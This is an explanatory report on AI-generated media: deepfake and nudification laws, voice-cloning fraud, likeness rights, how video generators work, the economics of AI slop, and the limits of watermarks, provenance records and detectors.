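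The Act's rules for platforms have applied since 19 May 2026. Sites and apps that host users' posts must let people report these images, and must remove a reported image and its copies within 48 hours of a valid request, as the official advice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) explains. The victim must identify the image and state in good faith that she didn't consent to it. If the platform ignores her, she can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rules. The Act doesn't let her sue the platform.

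Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a specific offence in England and Wales since January 2024. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create one of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to, even if it is never shared. The prosecution doesn't have to prove a wish to cause distress. The government also added provisions to its Crime and Policing Bill against people who make or supply nudification tools, so that police could act before there was a victim.

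From 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. Offering a nudify app therefore breaks the law, and regulators don't have to find a particular victim. General image generators can stay on the market only if they have adequate safeguards against this use, as Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A separate EU directive requires member states to make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime by June 2027.

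In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding a right over one's own likeness to copyright law. People could demand the removal of any realistic generated imitation of their face, body or voice shared without their consent, and claim compensation. They wouldn't have to show that the imitation was sexual or had damaged their reputation, so the right would also cover fake advertisements. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Parody and satire would remain legal, and courts would have to decide which imitations qualify.

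### What enforcement has shown so far

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025 and MrDeepfakes shut down a week later. They collected 48 weeks of posts from three other forums that hosted sexual deepfakes. To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they used activity in other pornographic categories on the same forums, weighted to match the earlier trend in deepfakes. Deepfake posts and requests stayed at or above that estimate on all three forums.

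So neither the prospect of federal prosecution nor the loss of a major site reduced activity there. But on one forum the rise began before either event, and the study can't separate the effects of the law and the closure. Its data also stop in September 2025, eight months before the removal duty applied. The study is good evidence that passing a law doesn't deter committed users, but it can't show whether the 48-hour rule helps a schoolgirl who reports a picture on a mainstream app.

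The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, when the duty began. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) points out that the Act makes platforms and people who share fakes liable, but not those who request them or promote the tools for making them. It also warns that relying on one federal agency could lead to selective enforcement.

In Europe, nine of the ten largest nudify sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU reported. The other, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The nine sites' operators hadn't complied voluntarily, but it was too early to judge enforcement. The European Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such tools from spreading. These inquiries may be more useful than fines, because an operator outside Europe can ignore a fine but still needs app stores and advertising to find customers.

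Some places have acted faster against individual users. According to Techdirt, police have arrested people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. Victims are suing xAI for allowing Grok to make the images, and in July 2026 xAI sued one of its users.

### The free-speech objection to fast removal

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that these images do serious harm, but argue that the Take It Down Act will also remove lawful material. A platform has 48 hours to decide whether a request is genuine. It risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up, but the Act protects it if it wrongly deletes one in good faith. The safest policy for the platform is therefore to delete whatever anyone reports, including news photographs, satire and pornography whose performers consented. The Act has no specific penalty for false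 requests and gives the person who posted the image no procedure to contest a request. Trump added to these worries when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself, too".

Supporters reply that delay is the main harm. The Swift post reached its 45 million views in well under 48 hours. Platforms have had years to act voluntarily. In one audit, Qiwei and colleagues (2024) posted fake nudes of invented people on X and reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright violations. X removed all the images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of those reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks. US copyright law gives platforms a strong legal reason to respond to complaints, but in 2024 no federal law gave them a similar reason to respond to complaints about intimate images.

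The audit strongly supports a legal duty. But copyright law also lets the poster contest a removal and penalises people who knowingly make false claims. Congress could add both provisions to the Take It Down Act without slowing the initial removal, so the objection is a better argument for amending the law than for a longer deadline.

Laws against the tools raise a different problem, because the same software can have both lawful and abusive uses. In July 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, arguing that it is unconstitutional. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks nudify apps deserve public contempt, but he also thinks Minnesota's law is much too broad and so may give Musk an easy victory.

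### Cloned voices and fraud

Voice cloning imitates a particular person's voice. Developers first train a model on recordings of thousands of speakers, from which it learns how voices differ. The model can then read any text aloud in a new voice, using only a short sample of that voice. Microsoft researchers announced such a model, VALL-E, in January 2023. They had trained it on 60,000 hours of speech, and it needed a three-second sample, so a voicemail greeting is long enough. When Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, tested six commercial voice-cloning services in 2025, four had no meaningful way of checking that the speaker had agreed to be cloned.

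Listeners are not good at spotting cloned voices. CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* reports that under 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake, but the figure comes from a security firm, which benefits from alarm. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in an experiment that participants correctly identified cloned voices as AI-generated about 60% of the time, and judged a clone and the real voice to be the same person about 80% of the time. Detection this poor is enough for fraudsters to exploit, since they choose the moment and give the listener a reason to hurry.

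The best-known fraud took place in Hong Kong in January 2024. An employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, got a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in London, asking for a secret transaction. He suspected a scam, but then joined a video call where he saw and heard the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fake. He made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). According to Hong Kong police, the criminals had prepared the video beforehand from public recordings, and the figures on screen gave orders rather than holding a real conversation. The fraud depended as much on an employee's habit of obeying senior managers as on the technology, and calling the finance chief back on a known number would have stopped it.

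Official figures suggest that such cases are a small part of fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 22,000 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with reported losses of about $893 million. That is around 4% of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses from all internet crime. Investment scams made up most of the AI total, which includes written messages and fake websites as well as cloned voices and faces.

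The true amount could be higher or lower. Many victims never report a crime, and a victim completely fooled by a clone has no reason to mention AI. Others blame AI without proof. A frightened parent on a bad phone line can mistake a stranger's sobbing for her child's, as happened in fake kidnapping calls long before voice cloning. The figure also doesn't show how much money the criminals would have made without AI, so we can't use it to judge how much AI has added.

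### Celebrities and the dead

Famous people have an older protection, the right of publicity, which lets them stop others from using their identity commercially. In the United States it depends on state law. In 1988 a federal appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her. The decision matters for AI because Ford hadn't copied any of Midler's recordings.

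Scarlett Johansson raised a similar complaint in May 2024. She had declined OpenAI's request to voice ChatGPT, then heard it speaking in a voice she found "eerily similar" to her own. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said it belonged to another actress, whom it had hired before approaching Johansson. If so, giving Johansson control over the voice would also restrict how the other actress could use her own voice.

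Dead people can't consent to the use of their likeness, so their estates and families have objected for them. In January 2024 the makers of a podcast released an hour-long comedy special in an imitation of the voice of George Carlin, who died in 2008. They agreed to take it down after his estate sued. The problem grew when OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025. Living people had to opt in before others could put them in videos, but the app allowed "historical figures". Users made crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and OpenAI stopped depictions of him that October at his estate's request. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father.

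The rule for living people had not always worked either. Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness appeared in Sora videos without his consent, and OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened its controls after he went to his union. OpenAI also let representatives of people who had recently died ask it to block those people's likenesses. This kind of opt-out helps famous families with lawyers, but the videos have usually spread before the family hears of them.

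The NO FAKES bill, which members of the US Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would replace this patchwork with a national right for everyone, famous or not, to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The right would pass to heirs for ten years after death, and they could renew it for up to 70 years if they kept using the likeness publicly. Victims could sue people who make or publish unauthorised replicas, and companies whose products are primarily designed to make them. Platforms would have to remove replicas after a complaint. The right would apply against anyone, whereas union contracts protect performers only on the jobs they cover.

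The actors' union, record companies, YouTube and OpenAI support the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes it for much the same reason as it opposed the Take It Down Act, which is that platforms would remove parodies and commentary to avoid liability. The bill exempts both, along with news and documentaries, but a platform would have to recognise them in time. The objection is stronger for this bill because a realistic imitation of a politician or singer is much more likely than a fake nude to be commentary of public interest. Another concern is who would hold the rights after a performer's death. A living adult could license a replica for no more than ten years at a time, which limits what a young actor can sign away. After death, the decision would belong to heirs or to a company that has bought the rights, and they may want to make a film that the actor would have refused.

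## 2025: video generators and feeds of synthetic video

The Sora app, whose users made the crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr., was one of several products that turned generated video into everyday entertainment in 2025. In 2023, a typical generated clip was silent, lasted a few seconds and became distorted when anything moved. A famous one showed the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti while his face and the pasta merged.

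### From one picture to a moving one

A video is a series of still pictures, often 24 a second. Running an image generator separately for each frame works badly because each run starts from different static, so a dog in one frame becomes a different dog in the next. Early video generators linked neighbouring frames, which reduced the flicker but did little to keep the dog looking the same if it disappeared behind a tree and came out two seconds later.

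Newer models remove the noise from the whole clip at once. A five-second clip of 120 frames, each 1,280 by 720 pixels, contains about 111 million pixels. An encoder first shrinks the frames, much as latent diffusion compresses a single picture, and also merges neighbouring frames, because they are nearly identical. If it shrinks each side by a factor of eight and merges every four frames, it leaves 30 grids of 160 by 90 positions. The software then cuts these grids into 108,000 patches of two by two positions, each covering a small square of the picture for a sixth of a second.

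Training works as it does for pictures, except that the software adds static to all the patches of a clip at once. To make a new clip, the program starts with 108,000 patches of pure static and cleans them all together, step by step. At each step the network compares every patch with every other patch, so its estimate for the dog coming out from behind the tree can draw on the patches where the dog went in. The dog therefore tends to keep the same collar. The model does this without a list of the objects in the scene, having only learned that dogs in real videos rarely change collars.

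These comparisons take a lot of computation. One frame has 3,600 patches, which makes about 13 million pairs, while the five-second clip has almost 12 billion pairs, or 900 times as many. Doubling the clip's length quadruples the number of pairs, which helps explain why generated clips are so short.

The latest models generate sound along with the picture. A second encoder compresses the soundtrack, and the network removes noise from picture and sound together, so that a mouth closes when the voice reaches a "b". Previously, someone had to dub a silent clip or run a separate audio program on it.

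### What improved and what still goes wrong

OpenAI used patches across space and time in the first Sora model, which it previewed in February 2024. Its clips lasted up to a minute and were far steadier than the spaghetti video, but they had no sound. OpenAI admitted that a person in them might bite a cookie and leave no bite mark. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compared this first model to GPT-1, the first of its GPT language models, and described it as the point where video generation started to look as if it was working.

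OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. The *Sora 2 System Card* lists more accurate physics, sharper realism and synchronised sound among the capabilities that earlier video models had struggled to achieve. OpenAI gave the example of a basketball player missing a shot. Older models might move the ball into the hoop anyway because the user had asked for a basket, whereas Sora 2 could let it bounce off the backboard.

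OpenAI chose that example itself, and Sora 2 still made plenty of mistakes. Clips circulating in 2026 also had obvious faults. *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, from Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, describes a children's counting video that showed the wrong number of cookies and a science video with misspelled words and misshapen letters. Either clip might come from an old or cheap generator, so they are poor evidence of what the best models get wrong, but they do show that many makers don't check their work.

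### Four releases in 2025

The year's first craze was for still pictures. On 25 March OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and people used it to redraw family photographs in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. By OpenAI's count, 130 million users made more than 700 million pictures with it in about a week. Image generators could already imitate an animation style, but now users could upload a photograph to a chatbot they already had and ask for the change. Artists complained, as the painter Greg Rutkowski had in 2022 about imitations of his work.

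Google released Veo 3 on 20 May. It generated eight-second clips with speech, background noise and sound effects, and was at first available only to Americans who paid about $250 a month. Because its characters could talk, one person could now make a short scene, such as a joke, a news report or a history lesson, without actors or a microphone. In September Google added a faster version to YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, for free.

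Until the autumn, AI videos mostly appeared among human-made ones on ordinary social media, but then two companies launched feeds made up entirely of AI videos. Meta opened Vibes inside its Meta AI app in late September, and Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) invited people to make clips or change the music or style of someone else's. OpenAI released the Sora app days later, with its new model and a feature that let users put themselves and consenting friends into scenes. The app soon drew complaints about the use of other people's likenesses and studios' characters.

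### Why OpenAI closed Sora

The app reached the top of Apple's US download chart, but interest faded quickly. New downloads fell 32% from November to December 2025, even though December is normally a good month for apps, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures cited in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, and did so on 26 April.

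The closure had more to do with cost than with rights. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. VentureBeat connected the decision to OpenAI's shift towards programmers and business customers, where its competitor Anthropic was growing fast. BGR's *OpenAI Is Shutting Down Sora* repeated reports that the app could be costing more than $15 million a day, but other reports put the figure at about $1 million, so neither number is reliable. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported that the app had also alarmed Hollywood. But Disney had by then agreed to license its characters to Sora, which suggests that OpenAI could have solved at least some of its rights problems by paying.

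An all-AI feed also has higher costs than a feed of videos that users film themselves. TikTok pays only to store and deliver its users' videos, while OpenAI had to pay to generate every clip as well, including the ones nobody watched.

Meta kept developing Vibes after the first rush of interest, and in February 2026 it was testing Vibes as a separate app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). In July the company announced a video model with its own sound in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*. Google and Elon Musk's xAI also kept developing video generators after OpenAI withdrew, and later in 2026 OpenAI was planning a return, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. These companies are the main American competitors. It is hard to say which has the best model, because each publishes clips it picked itself,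 and viewers may disagree about whether realism matters more than following the prompt exactly.

### Why slop pays

Slop is a common name for AI-generated media made carelessly and in bulk, usually to collect views. Some people use the word for anything made with AI, but the narrower sense is more useful here because the problem is largely that media costs so little to make this way.

Suppose someone posts 1,000 generated clips a month that cost 50 cents each, and the platform pays 10 cents per thousand views. One clip in a hundred gets a million views, and the others get a thousand each.

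| | Clips | Views per clip | Total views | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Others | 990 | 1,000 | 990,000 | $99 |
| All | 1,000 | | 10,990,000 | $1,099 |

The clips cost $500, so the maker has a profit of $599 even though 99% of them lost money. If h is the share of clips that are hits, the maker breaks even when

100h + 0.10(1 − h) = 0.50

which gives an h of about 0.4%, or one hit in 250 clips. Someone who spends $50 on each video, for instance on a few hours of filming and editing, would need half of them to be hits. A careful video probably has a better chance than a careless one, but it would have to be more than a hundred times better to make up for the difference in cost.

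The example also suggests why feeds fill up. As long as one hit in a hundred clips brings a good profit, more people will start making them. Viewers have only so many hours, so the additional clips compete for roughly the same number of views and the hit rate falls. It can fall to one in 250 before the business stops being profitable, or lower if clips become cheaper.

Actual earnings are uncertain. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* estimates that Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey in human situations, earns $4.25 million a year. The channel had 2.07 billion views by October 2025, which implies about $2 per thousand views. At that rate, even the failures in the example would make money. But the estimate comes from a website that multiplies views by an assumed average rate, and short videos usually earn much less per view than long ones. Kapwing did not know whether the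 channel received any advertising money.

Kapwing's wider count covered 15,000 leading YouTube channels, the top 100 in each country. Dömös (2026) reports in *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* that 278 of them showed only AI-generated videos and had a combined 63 billion views. Their estimated income was about $117 million a year, or some $420,000 per channel on average. The ten highest earners made an estimated $33.6 million of that, according to The Decoder. The count excludes channels that never became popular, so the average is no guide to what a beginner can expect to earn.

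Channels can also make money from sources other than advertising. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel that shows cute pets defeating wild animals, had what looked like a commission link to an online shop.

### The people who make it and watch it

The journalist Max Read, cited by The Decoder, found that most makers of slop live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya, Brazil and Vietnam, where YouTube can pay more than the typical wage. A few hundred dollars a month may be a decent income in Nairobi, though it is a poor return for a professional studio in Los Angeles.

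Generated video also lets people tell stories they couldn't afford to film. A day with a small crew can cost thousands of dollars. Jonathan Laramy's *Chloe VS History* puts a realistic generated presenter in scenes from the past that would otherwise require sets, costumes and an actress. AI also writes the scripts. Laramy says he cares about history, unlike some of his competitors, but viewers have criticised his videos for inaccuracies.

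Many people enjoy these videos. One maker, Garilao, had nearly 600,000 subscribers and nearly 500 million views in August 2025, according to Michigan Public. He used to mind comments that called his work slop, but now he answers them with a heart and thanks people for their engagement. The subscriber count is better evidence of demand than the view count, because people subscribe deliberately but may see a video only because it came next in their feed.

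Critics doubt that such popularity justifies the videos. Adam Bumas, who writes for the newsletter *Garbage Day*, told MPR News (2025) that an AI video about a kitten had no creative or educational purpose and was "purely to be engaged with". The same could be said of plenty of human-made entertainment, and the kitten video had been watched more than two million times. A better complaint is that these videos may take the place of others a viewer would have seen, since someone who enjoys the kitten for ten seconds hasn't agreed to a feed in which every fifth video is like it.

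### How much of it new users see

Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in October 2025 and watched the first 500 Shorts. It repeated the test on TikTok in May 2026. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) looked instead at the top 30 results for searches on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland.

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kapwing, YouTube | AI-generated videos among the first 500 Shorts | 21% |
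| Kapwing, TikTok | AI slop among the first 500 videos | 59% |
| *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, TikTok | Search results with AI imagery | about 25% |
| *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Instagram | Search results with AI imagery | about 5% |

Kapwing concluded that TikTok shows new users nearly three times as much slop as YouTube. But the tests were seven months apart, and video generators spread quickly in that time. The TikTok count also included low-quality compilations with an AI script and voice-over, even if none of the pictures were generated. Each result comes from a single account, and feeds adapt to what their users watch, so a second account might have produced a very different result. A heading in the TikTok report gives the share as one in three, which contradicts the report's count of 294 videos out of 500.

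New accounts show what a platform offers before it has any data on the user, but not what an established user sees. Someone who has spent three years watching football may get almost no AI video, while someone who lingers on videos of talking kittens may get more than 59%. None of these studies measured how much of people's viewing time goes to AI video, which only the platforms can know.

The amount also varies by subject. Kapwing checked 10,742 videos on TikTok's pages for popular hashtags and classed 57% of those in the children's category as slop, compared with about 34% in health and under 2% in fitness, music and fashion. On the page for #cartoonkids, people had made only three of the 100 videos. Cartoons are easy to generate and small children are unlikely to mind if they look strange, while fitness and fashion videos depend more on real bodies. The sample covers only videos featured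 on those hashtag pages, although Kapwing describes the 57% as a share of all TikTok videos aimed at children.

### What the platforms changed

YouTube has mostly tried to stop paying for slop, though it doesn't ban AI video. In July 2025 it clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos could not earn advertising money. A year later, according to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026), it said channels could lose this income if they uploaded large numbers of videos that were repetitive and low-quality, that were emotionally manipulative, or that showed AI characters discussing sensitive subjects. Constantin (2026) reported in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube also closed 16 channels with a total of 4.7 billion views. That is only about 7% of the 63 billion views that Kapwing had counted.

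Other platforms have focused on what people see. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists many of the changes. Pinterest lets users limit the AI-generated content in their feeds, and Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed. TikTok introduced a control for seeing more or less AI content in late 2025. In July 2026 it said it would test ways to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, money and medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*).

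Meta did less about AI video specifically. In July 2025 Facebook announced that accounts that repeatedly reposted other people's work would lose payments and reach, but this rule doesn't cover newly generated clips. Instagram later let users stop others from making AI remixes of their posts, which protects those users but doesn't reduce the amount of slop.

In the worked example, a platform would have to withhold about 55% of the maker's income before the business lost money, so catching a few clips isn't enough. Closing a channel is a harsher penalty, because the maker has to build an audience again. In 2025 a channel that posted only Shorts needed 1,000 subscribers and 10 million views in 90 days before YouTube would share advertising income with it. Changing what the feed recommends could work better still, because it also reduces income from shop links, which a platform's payment rules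 don't affect. A control that users have to find and switch on will probably have less effect, because most people leave settings alone.

The companies have reasons not to restrict AI video too heavily. Google owns YouTube and makes the Veo video generator, and Meta has its own video models. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, has said that a video that is 75% AI-generated is no better or worse than one that is 5% AI-generated. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology site 404 Media, told Michigan Public that platforms were not taking a hard stand because they were invested in AI and expected people to want such content within five years. In August 2026, YouTube announced a change in how it counts views, which creators feared would bring a deluge of slop (Mendez, 2026, *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*).

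Stricter enforcement can also hurt human creators. Constantin reports that people who make "faceless" videos, in which the creator never appears on screen, have complained that YouTube's campaign was penalising them. A narrated history video with stock pictures can look much like a generated one, even if its maker spent a week on research. YouTube was also testing surveys that ask viewers whether a video feels like slop, but viewers can mistake a dull human video for a machine-made one.

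## Labels, watermarks and detectors, 2023 to 2026

People often do little better than guessing when asked whether something is AI-generated. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. The experiments varied so much that none of these averages differs reliably from chance.

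Results with newer generators are similar. In a Microsoft quiz reported in 2025, about 12,500 people judged whether pictures were real or generated. They got 62% of 287,000 judgements right and did better on faces than on landscapes. Lavan and colleagues (2025) found that listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, compared with only 62% of real ones. Runway, which sells a video generator, tested 1,043 people on short clips from its own model and reported 57% accuracy. The company benefits from that result, but the figure matches the earlier average for video.

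People who often use language models can be much better at recognising AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that people who rarely used the models did little better than chance. But when five people who often used them for writing judged 300 articles, their majority verdict was wrong only once. They looked for formulaic structure and words that language models use often. Five careful readers don't represent the public, but their results show that the text still contained clues most people miss.

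Short lessons can make people better at spotting fakes. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) gave 1,200 Americans one of five short lessons or none, then asked them to judge 15 images. The lessons, which included written tips, a game and practice with feedback, improved recognition of fakes by up to 13 percentage points. They did not make people more suspicious of real pictures, as some earlier training had. But people scrolling through a feed aren't told to look for fakes. In earlier research that Geissler and colleagues cite, only 2% of participants examined images systematically, for instance by zooming in, without being told to. Advice to look for malformed hands also goes out of date once generators can draw hands correctly.

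### Signed records

Provenance metadata, a signed record attached to a file, avoids the need to guess from appearance. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. It works like this:

1. A camera or program writes down facts about the file, such as the time, the edits and whether an AI model generated it.
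2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even a tiny part of the contents.
3. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret key. A certificate connects that key to the signer, usually the company that made the camera or program and not the person using it.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If both match, nobody has changed the file since the company signed it.

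A valid signature proves who vouches for the record, but not that the picture shows what its caption claims.

The record often disappears when someone uploads the file. To save space, a social media platform usually decodes the picture, shrinks it and compresses it again. The new file contains different data, so the old hash no longer matches, and the platform's software may not copy the record across. A platform could check the original record and then sign a new one that lists the resizing as an edit, but this takes deliberate work. A screenshot loses the record too. According to TechInformed, C2PA's solution is to store a copy of the record elsewhere and find it again using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture.

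### A watermark in the choice of words

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive copying that strips out metadata. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) devised a simple one for text. Before a language model picks each word, their program uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, then makes the green words somewhat more likely.

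Suppose the model gives "cup" a probability of 70% and "mug" 30%, and only "mug" is green. If the program triples the weight of green words, the weights become 90 for "mug" and 70 for "cup", and the probability of "mug" rises to 56%. Either word suits the sentence, so the reader notices nothing. The green half of the vocabulary changes after each word, so no word is always favoured.

Someone with the key can recreate the division at every word and count the green words. In 100 words written by a person, about 50 should be green by chance. The standard deviation (the typical size of a chance departure from 50) is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a count of 70 is four standard deviations too high. Human text would score that high about once in 25,000 times.

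The same rate is much weaker evidence in a short text. If 14 of 20 words are green, the share is still 70%, but about one in 17 human texts of that length would reach it by chance. Rewriting also weakens the watermark. If a paraphrase destroys the pattern in half of the 100 words, the expected number of green words falls to 60, which about one in 35 human texts would reach. Computer code and exact quotations are hard to mark because the next word is often nearly certain. If that word is red and has a 99% chance, tripling the weight of the alternatives raises their combined chance from 1% to only about 3%.

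Google's SynthID for text uses a more elaborate version of this idea, eliminating candidate words over several rounds under secret scoring rules. Google researchers tested it in 2024 on nearly 20 million Gemini answers and found no noticeable difference in users' ratings.

To build SynthID for images, Google trained two networks together. One makes slight changes to pixels all over a finished picture, and the other learns to recognise those changes. During training, software crops, resizes, recolours and compresses the pictures before they reach the second network, so the networks learn a pattern that survives these edits. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. By July 2026 it was also working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026).

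A SynthID checker can recognise only pictures from generators that use SynthID, so a negative result doesn't mean a picture is real. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. Stable Diffusion's original software, for example, added one in a step that users could delete from the code. Watermarks can also be removed afterwards. Zhao and colleagues (2024) removed invisible ones by adding noise to a picture and using a diffusion model to clean it up. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can make a trivial change to it with an AI editor that adds a watermark, then call it fake.

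### How detectors work, and why they fail

Detectors look for unintended traces of AI generation. Most are classifiers trained on many examples to tell human and machine-made material apart. In pictures, the useful traces are often faint regularities in the fine detail. Compression removes fine detail first, and a new generator may leave different traces from those in the detector's training data. Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested freely available detectors on deepfakes that had circulated in 2024 and found that scores were 45% to 50% lower than in older laboratory tests.

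Text detectors may also use perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. If the model gave the words a one-in-four chance on average, the perplexity is 4, and if it gave them one in twenty, it is 20. Models tend to pick likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. But a generated story about a capybara who studies the stars will have high perplexity if the model measuring it isn't given the prompt.

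Binoculars, a method from Hans and colleagues (2024), corrects for this with a second model, which makes its own prediction at every point in the text. The software then calculates how unlikely those predictions are according to the first model. In a simplified example, the capybara story has a perplexity of 20 and the second model's predictions score 22. The ratio is 0.9, so the text is about as unpredictable as machine writing on that subject would be. A human version with a perplexity of 35 would have a ratio of 1.6. Short passages are difficult for this method too, because a few odd words can change the average a lot.

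Early text detectors made serious mistakes. OpenAI withdrew one in July 2023 that had caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors classified 61% of them as AI-written, probably because the writers used a smaller range of common words. Some later commercial detectors are far more accurate. The best one in a 2025 test by Jabarian and Imas made almost no errors on longer passages, but a result for a single paragraph is still weak evidence for a teacher who suspects a student of using AI.

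### Political deepfakes in the wild

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on political material that had circulated online. They used 232 images and 173 videos from Purdue University's database, including genuine items that someone had called fake. Most of the material was low-resolution and came from X.

Detectors from universities and a US government research programme did badly. Researchers measured how often each detector gave a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. Guessing would get 50%, and the best detectors got 75% for images and 74% for videos. One detector from the government programme missed 99% of the fake images. Commercial tools were better with images but uneven. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98%, while four of the tools tested scored below 65%.

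Those accuracy figures are hard to interpret because most of the items were fake. A program that calls everything fake would be right about 86% of the images and 81.5% of the videos, and every commercial tool scored lower than that on videos. The paper's published rates allow a more useful count of each kind of error:

| | Fake images missed | Real images flagged | Fake videos missed | Real videos flagged |
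|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 12% | 1 of 32 | 17% | 19 of 32 |
| Hive Moderation | 18.5% | 1 of 32 | 66% | 3 of 32 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 18% | none | 37% | 2 of 32 |
| Calling everything fake | 0% | all | 0% | all |

Hive Moderation was only 44.5% accurate on videos because it missed fakes. (One passage of the paper attributes the low score to flagging real videos, which doesn't fit the paper's own figures.) AI or Not scored 75% but called more than half of the real videos fake. A newsroom that wants to avoid denouncing a genuine recording would be safer with Hive.

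Thirty-two real images are too few to show how well a tool would work on a platform. If the true error rate were also one in 32, a tool checking a million genuine photographs would wrongly flag about 31,000 of them. According to the abstract, simple edits defeat the detectors, but in the results, compression, blurring and rotation made little difference to most of them, possibly because social media had already degraded the files. The tests date from September 2025, so they don't cover later detectors or fakes.

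### What platforms label

Meta announced its approach to labelling AI-generated content in February 2024 and has since launched a research demo that checks whether Meta AI made an image, according to *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026). Photographers found Meta's first label, "Made with AI", on real photographs after small retouches in Photoshop, because the software had recorded the use of an AI tool. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024.

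Missing labels are the bigger problem. In 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated items on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only about 30% of them. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with its C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and only in a description they had to open. Poor detectors don't explain that failure, since the file arrived with a signed statement of its origin.

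TikTok has also built a narrower tool, which finds videos that use a particular person's face. It went worldwide on 20 November 2026, ahead of the European elections due in 2027 (CP24, *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*, 2026). Users prove their identity through an outside company and then receive notifications (Kitson, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, 2026). Matching a known face is easier than deciding whether an unknown video is real. But the tool is for politicians and accounts with many followers (CNA, *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*, 2026), so it does not help a schoolgirl whose classmates have made a fake of her.

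### Which labelling laws are in force

Since 1 September 2025, China has required companies that generate content with AI to add a label people can see or hear, as well as a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and mark an item as AI-generated if they find it, possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says so, and suspected of being AI-generated if there are other signs. The rules forbid removing or forging labels. A user can ask a company for a copy without the visible or audible label, but the company must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

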